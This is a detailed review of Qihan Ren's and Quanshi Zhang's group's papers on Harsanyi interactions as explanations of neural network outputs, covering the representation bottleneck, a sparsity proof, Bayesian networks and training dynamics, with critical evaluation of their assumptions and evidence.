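# Qihan Ren's research on neural network interactions and the safety of self-evolving AI agents

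## Qihan Ren and the interaction method, 2021–2022

Qihan Ren is a doctoral student in computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who works on explaining neural networks and, more recently, on the safety of AI agents. The earlier papers, from 2021 on, try to show that a network's output on a given input can be explained by a small number of interactions, which are effects that appear only when particular parts of the input are present together. The later papers, from 2025, study how agents that change their own model, memory or tools can become less safe as they do so. Ren wrote nearly all of these papers with co-authors.

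Ren earned two bachelor's degrees through a joint programme, in computer science from the University of Michigan and in electrical and computer engineering from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Ren then stayed at Shanghai Jiao Tong for a doctorate under Quanshi Zhang, whose group studies explainable AI. Ren's earliest paper in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, is from 2021 and concerns networks that process 3D point clouds. From March 2025 to January 2026, Ren was a research intern at Shanghai AI Lab, with Dongrui Liu, an earlier co-author, as mentor. Ren then interned at the AI company MiniMax to work on reinforcement learning for long coding tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the company's May 2026 report on its language models, lists Ren as a contributor.

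"Ren et al." in this literature can refer to Qihan Ren or to either of two other researchers, so it is worth checking the first name. Qibing Ren is also a doctoral student at Qihan's university, supervised by Lizhuang Ma. Like Qihan, Qibing has spent time at Shanghai AI Lab and MiniMax and writes on AI safety, and the MiniMax report lists the two within four names of each other. Qibing also co-wrote a 2022 paper on robustness that uses the Shapley value, a favourite tool of Zhang's group. Jie Ren belongs to that group and is joint first author of one of its founding papers on interactions.

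### What an interaction is

Zhang's group asks whether a short list of symbolic patterns can faithfully describe how a network reached its output on one input. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Jie Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) reported that such patterns emerge in trained networks, even though a network computes through layers of weighted sums and nobody builds phrases or object parts into it. Their example is the sentence "sit down and take it easy", where "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down". If a network has learned that phrase, the three words should jointly affect the output, and this effect should disappear if any of them is missing.

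Checking this requires a way to remove words. Masking replaces part of an input, such as a word, an image patch or a table column, with a neutral baseline value, typically the average of that part over many samples. The network then runs on the masked input. For language models, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, replace the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, with a baseline vector. An input with n parts has 2^n masked versions, from everything hidden to everything visible.

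Write v(T) for the network's output when only the parts in the set T are visible. This has to be a single number, and the papers usually take log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The interaction of a set S of parts is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The formula comes from game theory. John Harsanyi used it to measure what a coalition of players achieves beyond what the smaller coalitions inside it already account for, and the papers accordingly call it the Harsanyi dividend or Harsanyi interaction. The number of parts in S is the interaction's order, which serves as the measure of its complexity.

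An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a network scores the sentiment of the phrase "not good" as follows:

| Visible words | Score | Interaction of exactly these words | Sum of all interactions among visible words |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "not", "good" | −2 | −2 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −3 | −1 + 2 − 3 = −2 |

"Not" scores −1 alone and "good" scores 2, so without any interaction the phrase would score 1. It scores −2, and the difference of −3 is the effect of the two words together. The Shapley value, an older and more common way of explaining networks, gives each part one number, in effect splitting every interaction equally among its members. "Not" would get −2.5 and "good" 0.5, which add up to the correct total, but nobody could identify the negation from those two numbers.

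These are AND interactions, since every member has to be visible for them to take effect. The group's later papers add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one member is visible, so they suit words that can replace one another. Formally, OR interactions are AND interactions with "masked" and "visible" swapped.

### An identity that holds for any function

In the last column of the table, the interactions among the visible words add up to the score every time. This is no accident of the numbers. For any set S,

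v(S) = Σ I(T), summed over every subset T of S.

This follows from substituting the definition of I into the right-hand side. For any fixed L inside S, the output v(L) then appears once for every T that contains L and lies within S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of parts more than L and a minus sign if it has an odd number more. If S has k more parts than L, these signs add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero unless k = 0, so every output cancels except the one where L is S itself, v(S).

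Jie Ren and colleagues call this a guarantee of faithfulness, because the interactions reproduce the network's output on all 2^n masked inputs. Qihan Ren, Junpeng Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* that the alternating signs are the only coefficients with this property. Both statements are correct, but the derivation doesn't use the fact that v is a neural network. The identity would also hold if v were a table of 2^n random numbers. The formula, a case of the Möbius transform, converts 2^n outputs into 2^n interactions and back. It only expresses the same outputs in another form, so it is no evidence about how networks reason.

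The evidence has to come from the number of interactions that matter. Approximating a random table of outputs on masked inputs would take nearly all of them. Jie Ren and colleagues found that 10 to 100 salient interactions, those with a considerable effect on the output, were enough to approximate the output on masked inputs for most of their networks. Lou and colleagues report 50 to 150 per prompt for large language models. A proof by Qihan Ren, published at a 2024 conference, addresses why so few interactions are needed.

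The number of salient interactions depends partly on the analyst's choices. Changing the baseline changes the interactions but not the network, and Jie Ren and colleagues tune the baseline within a small range around the average to get fewer salient interactions. They concede that the best baseline is an open problem. When OR interactions are included, the analyst must also choose how to divide the output between AND and OR interactions. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, learn this division by minimising a loss that favours sparse results. The exact matching holds whichever baseline or division is used. Cheng and colleagues also remove small noise from the outputs, because computing an interaction of order 10 involves adding and subtracting 1,024 of them, and small errors can accumulate.

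The other practical limit is the amount of computation. An input of twenty words already requires more than a million runs of the network, and an image has far more than twenty patches.

### The representation bottleneck

The first main result with Ren as a lead author used a different measure that takes less computation. It appeared in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), on which Huiqi Deng and Ren were equal first authors. Deng and colleagues presented the paper orally at ICLR 2022, a leading machine-learning conference.

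Their measure concerns two parts at a time. Pick parts i and j, and leave some set S of other parts visible as context. The pair's effect in that context is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S),

or in other words how much the presence of j changes the contribution of i. For "not good" with no other words it is −3, as before. Averaging over all contexts with exactly m parts gives the pair's interaction at context size m. The paper calls m the order too, which is confusing, because m counts the bystanders and leaves out the pair itself.

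The two measures are related but not interchangeable. In any one context, the pair effect equals the sum of all Harsanyi interactions that include i, j and any selection of the other visible parts. The interaction between i and j alone therefore contributes the same amount at every context size, so a network can be weak at middling values of m without lacking interactions of middling size.

Deng and colleagues found that the pair effect was weakest at middle values of m. They averaged its absolute size over pairs and inputs and plotted the result against m. The curve was high when fewer than about a tenth of the parts were visible, high again above nine tenths, and lowest around half. They saw this U shape in standard image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models on the CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet datasets) and in small networks trained on tables of census and television data.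 It also appeared throughout training. They call it a representation bottleneck and see it as a difference between networks and people. A person shown a few scattered patches of a horse recognises nothing, learns a good deal from half the picture, and gains little from the last few patches. This claim about people relies on everyday experience of vision, as Deng and colleagues measured only networks.

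Deng and colleagues trace the dip to training. The network's output is a weighted sum of pair effects plus the effects of single parts, so each update of the weights splits into one piece for every pair and context size. Each piece contains a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) averaged over all contexts of size m. The number of such contexts is the binomial coefficient C(n − 2, m), which is tiny when m is near 0 or n − 2 and enormous in between. If the gradients from different contexts point every which way, averaging a great many of them leaves little. Assuming that they average to zero, the theorem makes the strength of learning proportional to

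F(m) = (n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1)) · 1 / √C(n − 2, m).

The census data has 12 columns. With n = 12, the formula gives a learning strength that falls to about 3% of its m = 0 value at m = 5, then rises to 9% at m = 10.

The reliability of this explanation depends on its assumptions about training. Dividing by the number of contexts works only if their gradients are close to uncorrelated, which is a strong assumption for contexts that share most of their patches. To match the curves from real image classifiers, the authors also replace n with a smaller number, on the grounds that networks' features are redundant. Without this substitution, n would be the real number of patches, a couple of hundred, and the formula would put the middle of the curve more than 10^25 times below the left-hand end.

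The measured quantity is also an average over contexts, so it can shrink at middle values of m regardless of what the network has learned. If a table of outputs for a 12-part input is filled with independent random numbers, the typical pair effect at m = 5 is about 16 times smaller than at the lowest or highest m, because the random contributions cancel. The averaging may therefore produce some of the U shape, but it cannot produce all of it, since the researchers managed to remove the U shape through training.

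They did so with two additional training losses. Both use the change in output between a smaller and a larger set of visible parts, which emphasises a chosen range of context sizes. One loss rewards the network for classifying correctly from that change alone, and the other penalises it for classifying confidently from it. The first raised the pair effects in the targeted range and the second removed them. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained VGG-16 scored 90.5% and one pushed towards medium-sized contexts scored 90.3%, so the bottleneck does not seem to reduce accuracy much.

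The networks did differ in their resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input designed to cause errors. On the census data, an eight-layer network pushed towards large contexts and away from small ones had 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.3% for the normal network. On the television data the gap was much smaller, with 20.6% accuracy compared with 25.9%.

### The extended version of 2025

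Deng, Ren and colleagues returned to the subject in December 2025 with *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*. Deng and Ren were again equal first authors, and Deng was by then at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Hao Zhang, who had co-written the original paper, was not an author of this one. Zhuofan Chen, Zhenyuan Cui, Wen Shen, Peng Zhang and Hongbin Pei joined as new authors.

The new version finds the same U shape in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, for both images and text, and in networks for 3D point clouds. The text models are BERT and three related models, all used to classify short passages, so the result has not yet been shown for models that generate text. The theory is mostly the old theorem, explained better. The number of possible contexts, C(n − 2, m), is now called "contextual variability", and a picture of a bird illustrates the idea.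 Nearly complete views of the bird all look alike, while half-complete ones may show a tail, a piece of the body or mostly background.

More interesting are the experiments on fitting and generalisation, which the conference paper lacked. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet networks gave these results, where the gap is the difference between training loss and test loss:

| Type of network | Training loss | Gap |
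|---|---|---|
| Large contexts suppressed | 0.093 | 0.384 |
| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 |
| Small contexts suppressed | 0.004 | 0.761 |

Deng and colleagues describe a trade-off in which simple interactions help a network generalise and complex ones help it fit the training data. The gaps between training and test performance follow the expected order in all four combinations of network and dataset that they tabulate. The claim about fitting has weaker support, because networks pushed towards complex interactions never reached a lower training loss than normal ones, and on Tiny-ImageNet their loss was higher (0.027 against 0.016 for AlexNet). Final test accuracies were close across all the types of network, so the smaller gap in networks pushed towards simple interactions largely reflects a poorer fit to the training data.

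The new version also tests the robustness of networks pushed towards medium-sized contexts, and the results make the word "bottleneck" seem misleading, since it suggests a limit worth removing. Under attack on the census data, these networks scored 15.9% with five layers and 18.1% with eight, compared with 38.2% and 39.3% for normal networks. Networks with their large-context interactions suppressed did best, at 42.4% and 44.7%.

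## 2023: a proof that networks use few interactions

By early 2023, Zhang's group had repeatedly found that only a few of the 2^n possible interactions are salient, but could not explain why. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, counted about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in networks for tabular data, images and 3D point clouds. They called an interaction salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one on the same input. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, found the same pattern in the language model OPT-1.3B. Li and Zhang warned that there might be no theoretical proof of what they had observed.

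In May 2023, Qihan Ren, Gao and colleagues offered a proof of the sparsity part in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, which they presented at ICLR in 2024. The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture. They attribute sparsity to the task, arguing that a network should end up with few salient interactions if it has to handle partly hidden inputs and its confidence changes smoothly as more of the input is hidden.

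### The three conditions

Write u(S) for v(S) − v(∅), the confidence that the network gains when the parts in S become visible. Let ū(m) be the average of u(S) over all sets of m visible parts. The conditions are:

1. No interaction has an order above M, so I(S) = 0 whenever |S| > M.
2. Average confidence never falls as more of the input becomes visible, so ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
3. Average confidence falls no faster than a polynomial of degree p under masking, so ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

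Ren and his coauthors justify the first condition with the example of an interaction among 100 words. The interaction would vanish if any one word were missing, and they regard such a fragile pattern as a sign of overfitting. The other two conditions describe a network that tolerates having part of its input hidden. On average, a network that sees half the input keeps at least half of its confidence gain if p is 1, at least a quarter if p is 2, and at least about a thousandth if p is 10. Both conditions concern only averages, so hiding one misleading word can still raise the network's confidence.

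### From averages to a count

The proof starts from the identity that the interactions among the visible parts add up to the output. Let A(k) be the sum of all interactions of order k. When m of the n parts are visible, the chance that a given set of k parts is entirely visible is C(m, k)/C(n, k). Averaging over all choices of m parts therefore gives

ū(m) = Σ C(m, k)/C(n, k) · A(k), summed over k from 1 to M.

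The second condition means ū(m) is at least zero, and the third, with m′ = 1, means it is at most m^p · ū(1). The M unknown sums A(1) to A(M) must therefore give a ū(m) within this range for every m from n − M to n. Qihan Ren and colleagues show that the M + 1 equations for these averages determine the sums completely, so no sum can grow without limit while every average stays in range. They conclude that each A(k) is at most roughly n^(p+δ) · ū(1).

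The correction δ is a weak point because the theorem doesn't fix its value, and its upper limit rises as the sums of different orders offset one another.

The last step turns a sum into a count. Let τ be the threshold for a salient interaction, and let η(k) be A(k) divided by the total size of the order-k interactions, ignoring their signs. It measures the share of their effects that is left after positive and negative ones cancel. If R(k) interactions of order k each have a size of at least τ, their total size is at least τ · R(k), so

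R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|), or roughly n^(p+δ) · ū(1) / (τ · |η(k)|).

A lower threshold lets more interactions count as salient, so the bound rises. An invented example shows the role of η. Suppose the only interactions of order 2 are +3, +2 and −1. They sum to 4 and have a total size of 6, so η is 2/3, and with τ = 1 at most six interactions could be salient. If the −1 were −4.9 instead, the sum would drop to 0.1, the total size would rise to 9.9, and η would fall to about 0.01. The second and third conditions only limit sums, so they cannot rule out large interactions that cancel.

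This gap makes the theorem weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Suppose a network's confidence rises by 1 with each visible part. If half of the possible interactions at every order from 2 to M are then set to +1 and the other half to −1, with one left at zero when the number is odd, the averages stay the same. All three conditions therefore hold with p = 1, yet nearly every interaction up to order M is salient. Sparsity within those orders needs a fourth condition, that η is not too small. Ren and his coauthors treat near-cancellation as a separate case and note that the count remains far below the maximum unless η is exponentially small, but the three conditions allow η to be that small.

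The first condition also accounts for much of the reduction in the number of interactions. With 20 parts and M = 2, it alone leaves 210 possible interactions out of more than a million. The other two conditions lower the bound further only when p is well below M.

### Tests on language models

Qihan Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Each model read at least the first 30 words of a paragraph and predicted a later word. The researchers chose ten meaningful words as the input parts and masked only those.

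| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that met the second condition | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Average number of salient interactions | 28.73 | 50.53 | 30.13 |
| Average upper bound | 197.84 | 293.20 | 184.23 |
| Possible subsets | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The measured p was around 0.9 to 1.5. Sentences that broke the second condition had more salient interactions, as the theory suggests, with averages of 43, 80 and 66 for the three models. These were still a small share of the 1,024 interactions, so the condition is not necessary for sparsity.

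For the first condition, the researchers plotted the strength of interactions by order and found that high-order ones were usually close to zero in all three models. The comparison with the bounds barely relies on this, because it sets M to 9 with n = 10, which excludes only the subset containing all ten words. Even with M set this high, the condition seems to fail for some sentences. The counts in the table leave out order 10; with it included, the averages are 29.06, 50.71 and 30.16. Since each sentence has only one interaction of order 10, the differences suggest that it was salient in about a third of the sentences for OPT-1.3B, 18% for LLaMA-7B and 3% for Aquila-7B.

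Comparing the counts with the bounds also tests little. By the definition of η, |A(k)|/|η(k)| is the total size of the order-k interactions. With measured values filled in, the bound is this total divided by τ, and no list of numbers can have more entries above τ than that. The evidence comes from the counts themselves. Here 3–5% of the interactions pass the 5% threshold, whereas well over half would if the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers.

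Some of the researchers' choices favoured low counts, though it is hard to say by how much. They dropped sentences where revealing the ten words raised the model's confidence only a little, and these seem most likely to break the second condition. Before counting, they also fitted a small noise term to make the interactions small and subtracted it from the outputs.

The relative threshold also matters, because one dominant word can push most other interactions below it. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, OPT-1.3B completes "in a straight" with "line" in a sentence on Newton's laws. The word "straight" alone has an effect of 9.65, which puts the 5% threshold at 0.48. The next largest interaction has an effect of 0.62.

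### Parity and other exceptions

The clearest failure is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. Suppose the string is ten ones, masking turns a one into a zero, and the network outputs 1 for odd and 0 for even. Any single visible digit gives an output of 1, so its interaction is 1. Two visible digits give 0, so the interaction of each pair is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. The interaction doubles in size and flips sign with each further digit, so it is 4 for three digits and reaches −512 for all ten.

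All 1,023 non-empty sets therefore have an interaction, and 386 of these interactions exceed 5% of the largest. The output switches between 1 and 0 as digits appear, which violates the second condition. No M below 10 satisfies the first condition.

The authors also trained a three-layer network on 1,000 random ten-digit strings until it classified all of them correctly. They measured its p rather than counting its interactions, and got values between 9.9 and 19.7. Even at p = 9.9, n^p is about eight billion, far more than the 1,024 possible subsets, so the bound rules out nothing. They consider parity unrepresentative because it involves none of the kinds of patterns that classifiers normally detect. That is fair for object recognition, but it means the theorem covers tasks with a certain structure, not networks in general.

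They list several other exceptions:

- A network may recognise the sky from any one of many blue patches. This is one simple OR rule, but with ten patches it becomes 1,023 AND interactions of +1 or −1. The group's remedy is to extract OR interactions separately.
- The output may be a periodic function, such as the sine of the sum of the inputs.
- Random noise in the output creates many spurious interactions, especially complex ones.

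### Are interactions the network's inference patterns?

Qihan Ren and colleagues call salient interactions the "primitive inference patterns" that a network encodes. Exact matching cannot establish this, because it holds for any function. Sparsity, meaning that a few interactions are enough to predict the output on masked inputs, is a real finding about networks, but only about their inputs and outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on every masked input have the same interactions, even if they compute those outputs differently.

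Li and Zhang took a version of this worry seriously and asked whether interactions might be "just a mathematical transformation". They reasoned that meaningful interactions should recur, and ran three checks:

- **Across inputs.** For each category, a list of the 30 to 100 most frequent interactions covered more than 60–80% of the salient ones on a typical input.
- **Across networks.** They trained pairs of networks for the same task and checked how many of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other. The share rose from about 50% to 95% as they raised the first network's threshold. For randomly chosen interactions it was usually below 5%.
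- **In direction.** When an interaction was salient on several inputs of one category, it usually pushed the output the same way in over 80% of them. The minimum possible is 50%.

When they then randomly relabelled some of the training data, fewer interactions recurred across inputs. This is good evidence that recurrence reflects what a network has learned and is not an artefact of the formula. It doesn't show what happens inside the network, because some of the paired networks had different architectures and so could share an interaction without sharing the computation behind it.

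The evidence from language models is weaker. Shen and colleagues compared pairs of similar sentences that led OPT-1.3B to the same next word, such as two ways of saying that diabetes affects the body's ability to use glucose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the paired sentences' interactions was 0.565 for the top five and 0.416 for the top thirty, which is modest for near-paraphrases. Chen, Lou and colleagues wrote in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (2024), also from Zhang's group, that it was still hard to accept interactions as faithful primitives because they lacked generalisation power. They proposed a way to extract interactions that different networks share.

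Masking raises a separate problem, because a photograph with grey squares may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the squares. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Jie Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) agree that common baselines are unreliable and prove that a wrong baseline can create interactions that are not there. Their example is the function w(x − 2)(y − 3) at x = 3 and y = 4. The right baselines are x = 2 and y = 3, because either one makes the product zero, and they give a single interaction of size w between x and y. With baselines of 1 and 1, the same function has a constant term of 2w and interactions of −4w for x, −3w for y and 6w for the pair.

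To fix this, they learn the baselines. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, they measured how much interaction strength was left over or newly created after masking, relative to the original image. The ratio was 0.80 with average values as baselines and 0.12 with learned ones. On artificial functions with known correct baselines, the method recovered about 98% of them.

However, they define the best baseline as the one that gives the fewest salient interactions. This is a sensible way to find the truth for artificial functions made of a few simple terms. But nobody knows the right baseline for a real network, and this definition builds some of the sparsity into the measurement, so the measurement can't be independent evidence that the network is sparse.

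Qihan Ren and colleagues write that it is "still hard to say that the interaction is the ultimate explanation" of a network. The open problems they list include how to separate memorisation from logical reasoning and how to use interactions to describe learning.

### Independent evidence from longer inputs

The most useful outside evidence concerns inputs much longer than ten words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, presents a method that handles about 1,000 input parts. Trying all 2^1000 masks is impossible, so the method chooses tens of thousands of them using an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals. If only a few sets of parts matter, the method can identify them from the pattern of outputs. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time treat "never" and "fails"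 as separately positive, while SPEX identifies the double negative.

Kang and colleagues tested a small sentiment classifier on film reviews and tested the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two question-answering datasets. For each input, they used the short list of interactions to predict the model's output under 10,000 random masks. On long inputs, these predictions were up to 20% more faithful than predictions from methods that score each part of the input separately. This supports sparsity on inputs well beyond the ten words used in the 2023 tests, because a short list would predict poorly if thousands of other interactions mattered.

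SPEX supports a different kind of sparsity, though, because it uses a Fourier transform, which is built from parities instead of AND interactions. The parity task for which Qihan Ren's theorem fails to guarantee sparsity needs just one Fourier term and a constant, whereas a single AND interaction among k parts spreads over 2^k terms. We can therefore infer little directly about the number of terms in one system from the number in the other.

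The difference is manageable for small sets. Most of the terms Kang and colleagues find involve fewer than five parts, and a parity of four parts amounts to 15 AND interactions. They chose the Fourier version because an earlier algorithm that exploited sparse AND interactions had failed in practice, where the conversion amplified noise.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) presents a later method that needs about a tenth as many model runs. It relies on the observation that when a large set of parts matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. AND interactions would produce this pattern, because each one has Fourier terms for every subset of its members. Many other functions would also produce it, so the pattern fits the group's account but doesn't rule out others.

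## 2023–2024: why networks learn simple interactions first

The sparsity proof assumed that a network has no interactions above some order. Two other papers with Ren as joint first author give a reason to expect high-order interactions to be weak: noise disturbs them most. An interaction among ten words depends on all ten, so disturbing any one of them changes it. The 2023 paper applies this idea to networks with uncertain weights, and the 2024 paper to ordinary networks during training.

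### Networks with uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of one fixed number, and it makes a prediction by drawing several sets of weights and averaging the results. In *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) argue that this uncertainty in the weights makes high-order interactions harder to learn. Their result covers only "mean-field variational" networks, where each weight has its own independent Gaussian distribution, and not other kinds, such as networks that randomly switch off units when making predictions.

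The Bayesian network's uncertain weights are hard to analyse, so Ren and Deng's team first replaced them with noisy inputs. They gave an ordinary network the averages of the Bayesian network's weights and added random noise to its inputs and to the features computed in its lower layers. They then tuned the noise layer by layer until the two networks' features had similar distributions. For four combinations of network and dataset, the remaining KL divergence in the last layer was 0.06 to 0.16, where zero means identical distributions. A crude baseline that gave every feature the same mean and variance had divergences of 4.50 to 21.38. That baseline is easy to beat, but the team's divergences are also small in absolute terms.

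The next step is to work out how much an interaction fluctuates when its inputs are noisy. Let τ be the distance by which masking moves each input part towards its average value. (In the sparsity proof, τ was the threshold for a salient interaction.) Ren and colleagues write the interaction as a Taylor series and keep only the simplest term, which is the interaction's effect U multiplied by one factor for each member. Without noise every factor is 1. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ turns each factor into 1 + ε/τ, where ε is the noise on that member, and the average square of this is 1 + (σ/τ)². Since the noise on different members is independent, the averages multiply, and the variance of the interaction is

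U² · ((1 + (σ/τ)²)^|S| − 1).

If the noise is half the masking distance, (σ/τ)² is 0.25. The variance is then 0.25U² at order 1, 2.05U² at order 5 and 8.31U² at order 10, so an interaction of order 10 typically fluctuates by almost three times its own size.

The paper describes this growth as exponential, which is accurate for strong noise. With weak noise, the formula gives a variance nearly proportional to the order. At (σ/τ)² = 0.01, for example, the variance is 0.01U² at order 1 and 0.10U² at order 10. For the other terms of the Taylor series, the paper proves that variance increases as an interaction gains members, but the guaranteed increase can be arbitrarily small. In measurements on real networks, the variance grew roughly exponentially with order, both with noise added to the inputs and with different weights drawn for a Bayesian network.

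Finally, to connect fluctuation to learning, suppose a network fits a target with a weighted sum of interactions whose activations vary with the noise. A large weight on an unstable interaction adds a lot of error, and the best weight is proportional to the mean of the interaction's activation divided by its variance. In the example above, an order-5 interaction would get about 1/8 the weight of an order-1 interaction, and an order-10 interaction about 1/33.

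This result requires different interactions to activate independently. Ren and colleagues justify this by saying that two random interactions usually overlap little. That is reasonable for pairs of words in a long text, but much less so for high-order interactions, which are the ones that matter here. In the census data, which has 12 columns, two random interactions of order 6 share three columns on average, and any two of order 7 or more must overlap.

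There is also a gap between the first step and the other two. The proof covers noise at the input of one layer at a time. Above the first layer, that input consists of hidden features, so the argument there is about interactions among those features, not among words or image patches.

### Three comparisons with ordinary networks

Ren and colleagues tested the prediction on two tabular datasets and on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared:

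- a trained Bayesian network with an ordinary network that used its average weights;
- a trained ordinary network with a Bayesian network made by adding uncertainty to its weights;
- an ordinary and a Bayesian network trained separately to the same training accuracy.

High-order interactions were much weaker in the Bayesian network in all three comparisons. However, only the comparison between separately trained networks can show a difference in what they learned, because the other two keep the average weights the same and change only the uncertainty around them.

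Even there, some of the difference may come from averaging. The researchers computed the Bayesian network's output by averaging the probabilities from ten draws of the weights, which would partly cancel any high-order interactions that differ at random between draws. Averaging ten separately trained ordinary networks might have a similar effect and would have been a useful control.

Ren and colleagues deny that their result means Bayesian networks are less capable. An ordinary network is a Bayesian network with zero uncertainty in its weights, so a Bayesian network can still learn a complex interaction when the task requires it, by reducing the uncertainty of the relevant weights. They also suggest that avoiding complex interactions could be an advantage, because such interactions generalise poorly and are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The measured benefit was small. Under attack, the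 Bayesian network scored 77.5% on the census data, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary network with the same average weights. On the television data, the scores were 53.5% and 50.5%.

### Two phases of training

In May 2024, *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported a pattern in how ordinary networks acquire interactions. Junpeng Zhang was the first author, and Ren was not involved. The team added up the sizes of all salient interactions of each order and tracked these totals through training.

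Before training, medium-order interactions dominate. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrink until almost only low-order ones are left. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of gradually increasing order, and the gap between test and training loss widens. This gap is the usual measure of over-fitting, where a network learns details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

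Zhang and colleagues explain why medium-order interactions dominate before training by assuming that every interaction in an untrained network is random noise of the same typical size. The total strength of each order is then proportional to the number of possible interactions of that order. With ten input parts, there are 10 possible interactions of order 1, 252 of order 5 and one of order 10, so medium orders dominate mostly because they have more possible interactions.

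The researchers defined the start of the second phase as the epoch (pass through the training data) at which the loss gap began to grow, so the two coincide partly by definition. They did find that most networks had only interactions of the lowest orders just before that epoch.

The pattern appeared in image classifiers (LeNet, AlexNet and VGG), two small BERT models that classify film reviews, and DGCNN, a network for 3D point clouds. It doesn't conflict with the U shape that Deng and colleagues found, because they define order differently.

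### Training as falling noise

Qihan Ren, Junpeng Zhang and four co-authors then gave a mathematical account in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, published at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. They treat a partly trained network as a fully trained one with noise added. The weights start out random, and training gradually replaces this randomness with useful values, so the noise level σ falls over time.

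If each output on a masked input has independent noise of variance σ², an interaction of order |T| has noise of variance 2^|T|σ², because it combines 2^|T| outputs. Unlike in the 2023 formula, this variance grows exponentially with order at any noise level. The explanation for the medium-order start instead assumed equal noise at all orders. With ten parts, switching to the new assumption moves the peak only from order 5 to order 6, so the start is still medium-order.

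In the model, learning is then a regression. The "true" interactions are those of the fully trained network, and the half-trained network has whichever weights fit them best, on average over all masked inputs, given the current noise. The solution is a matrix that converts the true interactions into the half-trained ones. It depends on how often each pair of interactions is active at the same time and on the noise variance of each interaction. Without noise, the matrix leaves the interactions unchanged. As the noise rises, it shrinks them and mixes the effects of those that overlap.

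A simplified case, which is not in the paper, makes the effect of order easier to see. Suppose the network fits a single interaction T on its own. All members of T are visible in only one of every 2^|T| masked inputs, so a high-order interaction rarely helps the fit, while its noise does harm on every input. The best compromise is to learn a share of the true effect equal to

1 / (1 + 4^|T| · σ²).

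| Noise σ² | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

At the higher noise level, the network learns almost all of an order-1 interaction and very little of an order-5 one. When the noise falls by a factor of 100, it learns the order-5 interaction to a similar extent. Half of the exponent comes from the extra noise and half from the rarity of the interaction, so the network would learn simple interactions first even if all orders were equally noisy.

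In the full model, where interactions overlap, the claim that simple ones are learned first depends on the paper's Proposition 1. This proposition is that the rows of the matrix for low-order interactions are larger than those for high-order ones, and that this advantage shrinks steadily as the noise falls. The appendix proves the surrounding theorems and lemmas, but supports the proposition only with plots of the ratio between neighbouring orders, computed for several input sizes and noise levels. The ratio is easy to work out at the two extremes: it is 1 without noise and approaches √10, about 3.2, as the noise grows without limit. Only the plots support the steady change in between. Calling this a "proof" is therefore a little generous, although a numerical check of a fixed matrix is fairly strong evidence for the sizes tested.

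Two simplifications in the noise model seem more serious. The authors assume that the noise on different interactions is independent, but interactions computed from the same outputs share some of their noise. They also assume that all interactions of the same order have the same relative noise. Their lemma implies that relative noise should be smaller for interactions with a larger effect, so a strong complex interaction might be learned before a weak simple one.

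### How well the model fits

The researchers trained AlexNet, VGG, BERT and DGCNN models on six datasets and compared the predicted strength of interactions of each order with the measured strength. They used ten parts per input and 50 test inputs per network. The predicted and measured curves match well in the second phase, but the comparison was set up in a way that strongly favored the theoretical model.

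The "true" interactions came from the finished network, so the model could not have predicted which interactions a network would learn. The researchers also chose σ² at each epoch to give the best match. With no noise, the model reproduces the finished network exactly, and with much noise it leaves mainly low-order interactions, so adjusting σ² moves the prediction between these two extremes. A good fit does show that real networks pass through roughly the intermediate shapes that the model predicts, in the order expected from falling noise, but it can't confirm that noise is the cause. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know exactly how σ² relates to training progress.

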